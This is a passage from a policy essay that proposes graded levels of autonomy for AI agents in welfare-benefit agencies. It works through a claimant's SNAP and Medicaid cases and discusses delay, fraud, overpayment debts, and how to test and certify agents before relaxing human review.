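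Staged launches and daily limits would not reveal an unlawful rule. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that when an agent handles a whole class of actions, the important human decision may be approving the policy that governs them. The paper adds that the less time people have to intervene, the more important it is to have limits and means of reversal in place beforehand.

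Benefit agencies need the separate legal approval that robodebt lacked. The lawyer who gives it should not report to whoever promised the savings. The written opinion should cover what counts as proof, what happens if a claimant does not reply, and whether the notice explains the real reason. The agency should get a new opinion when the law or the data source changes. This check applies at every grade, because even a generous rule can be unlawful and leave thousands of families with debts.

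### One household, six actions

Nadia's agency uses an agent that follows these grades. Her SNAP renewal is due in March, and the payslip she uploads is blurred. The agent records that it cannot read the file and texts her for another copy (Grade 1). If the message is a mistake, she loses a minute.

Nadia's children are due for Medicaid renewal the same week. Wage records show that both children qualify, but Nadia may now earn too much to qualify herself. The system renews the children's coverage immediately (Grade 2) and sends Nadia a form about her own eligibility. The children stay covered even if she doesn't respond.

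In April the agency receives an email in Nadia's name asking it to send a replacement benefit card to a new address. The agent calls the phone number already on file and gets no answer. It prepares the request for an official, who tries the number again the next day (Grade 3). Nadia answers and says she has not moved. Her old card worked throughout, so the check did not interrupt her access to benefits.

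She does have extra shifts and reports them that month. The rules program calculates that her SNAP benefit should fall by $96 a month. A reduction is an adverse action, so the case goes into an official's queue (Grade 4). The official is busy and reaches it two months later.

By then Nadia has received $192 too much because an official was slow, although she did everything correctly. The agency considers reclaiming the money. The agent lists her report, the date it arrived and the two payments. An official has to decide whether she owes the money and, if so, whether the law lets the agency waive the debt (Grade 4 again).

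In September a wage database links her to a second employer, but the job belongs to another N. Brooks. The agent compares the dates of birth, finds they differ and asks the employer to confirm. It reports the mismatch and closes the inquiry (Grade 5). If the dates had matched, it would have sent both sides' evidence to an official, and her payments would have continued in the meantime.

### When waiting for an official does harm

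Nadia's $192 shows that a safeguard can hurt the person it is meant to protect. New applicants can be hurt more, since they receive nothing while they wait. Staff are also scarce, and Propel reports nearly 400 vacancies at Pennsylvania's human services department alone.

Agencies can reduce delays mainly by taking clear approvals out of the officials' queue. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 new claims a month and officials spend 45 minutes on each, or 7,500 hours in total. If the system approved 6,000 clear claims under Grade 2, officials could spend 75 minutes on each of the other 4,000. Including 150 hours for a sample check, the total would be 5,150 hours. Difficult claims would get more attention, and everyone would wait less. The saving would be much smaller in a programme where most people have irregular incomes, because fewer claims would be clear.

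Delay does justify moving one kind of refusal from Grade 4 to Grade 3, where the claim would fail even if every disputed fact were settled in the claimant's favor. This was true of the Brazilian pension claims in which all the declared years together were too few. An official has nothing to weigh and can confirm the total in a minute, and the claimant can appeal or apply elsewhere sooner. The refusal should go back to Grade 4 if the claimant may have left something out, because facts that the form never asked for could also help the claim.

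A missed deadline should also have a consequence for the agency. If no official has decided a new claim by the deadline and the available data support the claim, the system could start a provisional payment under Grade 2. This would need a legal basis and a rule that the household does not have to repay the money if it answered honestly.

### Officials make mistakes too

Officials wrongly refuse people every day, and in Brazil the audited error rate was slightly higher for staff than for software. Methods of choosing who gets help also worked poorly before AI. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44% of the people they were meant to reach. Those schemes used many methods, so the figure is not an error rate for officials. A machine-learning system in Togo missed 53% of eligible rural households.

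Feng and colleagues note that involving a person can make a result worse, for example when the information is too complex for them to follow. This supports Grade 2. If the data show that a family qualifies under the rules, having an official review the case first can add delay and mistakes.

That argument supports automatic refusals less strongly. If an official and an agent make different mistakes, they can catch each other's, but nobody catches the mistakes of an agent acting alone. An official can also change her mind when a claimant explains something on the phone. Agents may become good at such conversations, but that still has to be shown with real claimants.

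The objection does add a task to Grade 1. An agent should check every refusal that an official makes and alert a second official if it finds signs that the claimant qualifies. If officials wrongly refuse 100 out of 1,000 people and the agent flags half of those cases, the second official could reverse up to 50 of those refusals. A false alarm takes only some staff time. The agent should not challenge approvals in the same way, because the agency would then be back to searching paid claims for reasons to stop them.

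### Easy approvals and fraud

If people learn that certain data triggers an automatic payment, some will try to supply that data. Grade 2 offers some protection, because the decisive records must come from a source the claimant does not control. A false payslip will not pass if it does not match the wage database.

Matching applications to wage records is vulnerable to stolen identities. If a thief applies as a real low-paid worker, the details will match that worker's wage record. The match confirms that the worker qualifies, but not that the worker is the one applying.

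Random checks would expose a large fraud scheme but few people acting alone. If an agency checked 2% of claims and had approved 500 fraudulent ones, it would expect to check ten of them and would almost certainly check at least one. A single fraudulent claim has a 98% chance of not being checked. Even when the agency discovers a scheme, it has already sent the first payments.

Because of this objection, the first payment to a new claimant moves from Grade 2 to Grade 3 unless the agency has confirmed her identity separately, such as at an interview. Renewals for people the agency already knows can stay in Grade 2. The official should have a short deadline and look only at identity, since reopening the whole claim would bring back the delay. Limits on how many claims can share a bank account or phone number would help too, with exceptions for shelters and other places where claimants share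 contact details.

Neither change would stop someone who hides cash earnings, which no wage database records. Staff also miss much of this income. If an agency responded by sending every approval back to staff, all honest claimants would have to wait, and staff would probably not catch many dishonest ones.

### When a generous mistake becomes a debt

Grade 2 assumes that officials can undo a wrong approval, but a SNAP household may then have to repay money it has already spent.

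Early checks limit the harm from errors. If an agent overpays a household by $100 a month, the debt is $100 when the agency catches the error after one month, but $1,200 when it catches the error at the next annual renewal. With each automatic approval, the agency should also tell the claimant in one sentence which figures it used, such as "we counted pay of $1,500 a month", and ask her to reply if they are wrong, because she may be the only person who knows that her hours changed last week.

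The best remedy is to change the law so that honest claimants do not pay for an agency's errors. Until that happens, approving a claim from someone whose pay varies widely should move from Grade 2 to Grade 3, with an official confirming the figure that the agency will use. If that would delay the first payment, the agency could pay the amount due on the claimant's highest recent earnings and add the rest later.

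A reduction should move from Grade 4 to Grade 3 when the claimant reported the change herself and confirmed the new figures. An official would take a minute or two to compare Nadia's report with the calculation, and Nadia would still get notice and a right to appeal. Her benefit would fall in May instead of June or July, so she would avoid much of the $192 debt. If she questions the figures or does not answer, the case goes back to an official for a full decision.

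### Evidence that would justify more autonomy

Before an agency loosens a grade, it should check which grade it is using in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent has more autonomy than the policy states if people approve its actions as a formality. The paper recommends planting errors, tracking rejection rates and measuring how long approvals take. An official who approves 200 card replacements an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. Her agency has in effect moved card replacements to Grade 2 without testing whether that is safe.

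Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent without help, then add more human involvement in each round until it reaches a target. An agency could adapt this by using closed files to compare the agent alone, the agent with an approver, and an official who decides first. The agency would need separate targets for wrongful denials and overpayments, because the usual target, the share of tasks completed, would be a bad one here. The officials in the test should have a normal workload.

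Before moving some terminations from Grade 4 to Grade 3, the agency should show that the agent's proposals contain fewer wrongful denials than officials' decisions on the same files, and that officials catch most of the planted errors when they approve proposals. It would have to investigate the outcomes fully, including for people who never appealed. If it found no wrongful terminations among 300 random proposals, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%, but showing a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000. It would need samples of this size for each group that might fare worse, such as farm workers or people who need an interpreter.

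At three hours per file, 3,000 investigations would take 9,000 hours, or 12 weeks for 20 full-time staff. By then the vendor might have replaced the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, tools and working environment. A change to any of these would require a renewal, though renewal could be quick if the change was minor. On that principle, an agency that installs a new model should return to the stricter grade until it has repeated the tests. It may prefer to keep an older model that it has tested thoroughly.

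Changes to bank details need a different kind of evidence, because even a long run of failed attacks would not show that the next one will fail. The agency could design the process so that the decision does not depend on the agent's interpretation, for example by having the claimant log in securely and having the bank confirm that the account is in her name. If professional attackers could not defeat that process in a realistic test, bank detail changes for existing claimants could move from Grade 3 to Grade 2, with a daily limit and an alert to each claimant's old phone number.

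Greater accuracy alone would not justify moving fraud findings out of Grade 5. A fraud finding depends on what the claimant knew and intended, and the claimant needs a chance to answer the accusation however accurate the agent has been in other cases.
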